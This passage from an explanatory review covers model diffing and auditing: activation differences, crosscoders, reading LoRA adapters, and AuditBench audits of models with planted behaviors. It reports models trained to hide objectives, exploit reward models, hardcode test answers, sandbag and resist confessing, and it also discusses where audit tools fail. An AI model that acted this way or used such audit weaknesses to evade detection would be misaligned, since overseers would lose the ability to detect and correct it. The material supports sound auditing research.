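Comparing activations can detect the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to it. In the rank-one example, the output for the input (3, 1, 0) did not change because v was exactly perpendicular to that input. If v were (0.1, 0, 1), fine-tuning would change the output for the same input by (0.3, 0). Averaging over thousands of texts can make a small shift like this easy to detect.

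*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shifts in 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations. They used the model itself to translate this difference into words. They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers responded to a request for a joke about a barista with "cozy cat coffee".

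They gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

The researchers think the models had overfitted. Every training example shared a theme, so a model could improve its predictions by always representing that theme. When the researchers removed the shift, three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of those three got better at predicting ordinary text.

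A crosscoder can, at least in principle, separate several changes that an average difference would mix together. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, so a feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model may be something the fine-tuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the models. It found a feature that explained the new behavior in all 10 narrowly fine-tuned models it was tested on, while three earlier versions of the crosscoder each found such a feature in four to six of the 10.

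Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies, by matching their activations token by token on the same text. Subtracting the two models' weights would be meaningless because the rows and columns of their matrices don't correspond.

### Reading an adapter or running it

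*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of weight analysis and activation analysis. The researchers took adapters that each encode a document teaching a language model a skill, such as reviewing code, and tried to recover the document from the adapter. The table gives the share of a document's key instructions that each of three methods recovered for 37 skills, and what happened when the researchers swapped in another skill's adapter.

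| Method | Correct adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A writer uses words and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The model with the adapter writes the document | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| The model with the adapter writes it, using those words and instructions too | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The first and third rows use the same adapters, so running the adapter roughly doubled what the researchers recovered. The second row uses adapters with some further training. For all 37 skills, the researchers could use the weights to identify the correct document among 237 candidates. But identifying which document an adapter encodes is much easier than recovering the document's contents. When the researchers trained a network to encode all the adapter's weights for the writer, the encoding conveyed only about one bit of information about a typical document.

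Running the adapter worked well only if the adapter had stored the text. Other adapters were trained on answers that a document had influenced, but not on the document itself. These adapters yielded 1% to 2% of the instructions, although they still improved the model's performance on the relevant tasks.

In another experiment, Swadha and colleagues hid an arbitrary rule in adapters for a household text game. One adapter made the model type "inventory" just before its winning move. In the weight difference, "inventory" ranked first among the words that this adapter promoted, but it also ranked first for an adapter without the rule. The activation difference was more specific. After the researchers subtracted what three adapters had in common, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose the layer after seeing the results, which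 makes the activation result look somewhat better than it is. The subtraction may also explain part of the advantage, since a similar step improved the weight results in the skill experiment, raising the share of an adapter's top 40 words that occurred in its document from 40% to 73%.

Weights were useful for locating the rule. The model still followed the rule in 92% of practice games when only the adapter's changes to MLP layers were kept, compared with 7% when only its changes to attention were kept.

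However, neither kind of internal evidence was necessary to discover the rules. An agent stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 attempts by playing the game with both versions of the model and noting where they acted differently. It had tools for inspecting internal signals but never used them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

A hidden objective is harder to find than a fixed habit because it can show up in many ways. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke bad behavior. They could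 not compute a weight difference because, as Goel and colleagues point out, under the rules they had no access to the original model.

Human audits like this are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests. They had also trained the models not to confess to these behaviors. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if one was right.

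Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's weights or activations. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

Activation tools helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

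Activation tools could still make a large difference in individual cases. One model's answers were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. Two of the tools that vary the prompts reached 15.

Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

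The original *AuditBench* comparison included no tool that reads weight differences. *LoRAcles* has since reported state-of-the-art results on the benchmark from language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. A related model, *LoRAcle*, was trained on about 13,400 fine-tuned models. Its predictions were worse with the wrong model's weights than with random noise, so it must be using what the weights contain.

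*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended Diff Interpretation Tuning to larger models and a wider range of behaviors, and added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. But *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best prompting tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point.

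The adapter was less successful at explaining why a model behaved as it did. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a copy of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, released with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviors, up from 2 without it. However, its answers never identified the objective behind all of them, which was to please reward models.

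False reports are also common. Two other models deliberately underperformed on tests, and with the adapter they reported this kind of behavior in 33.0% of their answers. Models that didn't underperform falsely reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

These audits don't show whether weights or activations are more useful. No published test appears to have had the same auditor investigate models with hidden objectives, first with a weight difference and then with an activation difference. The *AuditBench* models could be used for such a test because their original model is public.

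### Broad training and missing originals

Most of these successes involve models that learned one narrow thing, and the traces can fade quickly when training is more varied. Minder and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary text mixed into the fine-tuning data. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, their agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace. The general training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for real ones, and *AuditBench* lists the same weakness among its limitations.

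Broad training is a problem for weight differences too, because it changes many weights at once and singular value decomposition may mix new behaviors that use overlapping directions. Even among the skill adapters, most of the change was common to all of them, and only 11.6% (measured by squared size) was specific to a skill.

Zhong and Raghunathan found differences between three widely used chat models by examining which of a million conversations gave the most extreme readings along particular directions in each model. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, while the others used them in 26% and 6%. No direction in OLMo concerned politics, although about 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning examples did. The researchers suggest that those examples may not have changed the model's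 behavior, but the method could also have missed a change.

Outside auditors often don't have the earlier version. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the final weights instead of the difference between the two versions, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others. *Weight Oracles* also works without an earlier version, but only on tiny networks.

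Even an auditor who has the earlier version learns only what changed after it, because a harmful behavior that was already there cancels out of the weight difference. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar with two of the *AuditBench* behaviors. When fine-tuning added the behavior to a model their adapter had been trained on, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behavior was already in the starting model, the rate was 8% to 10%.
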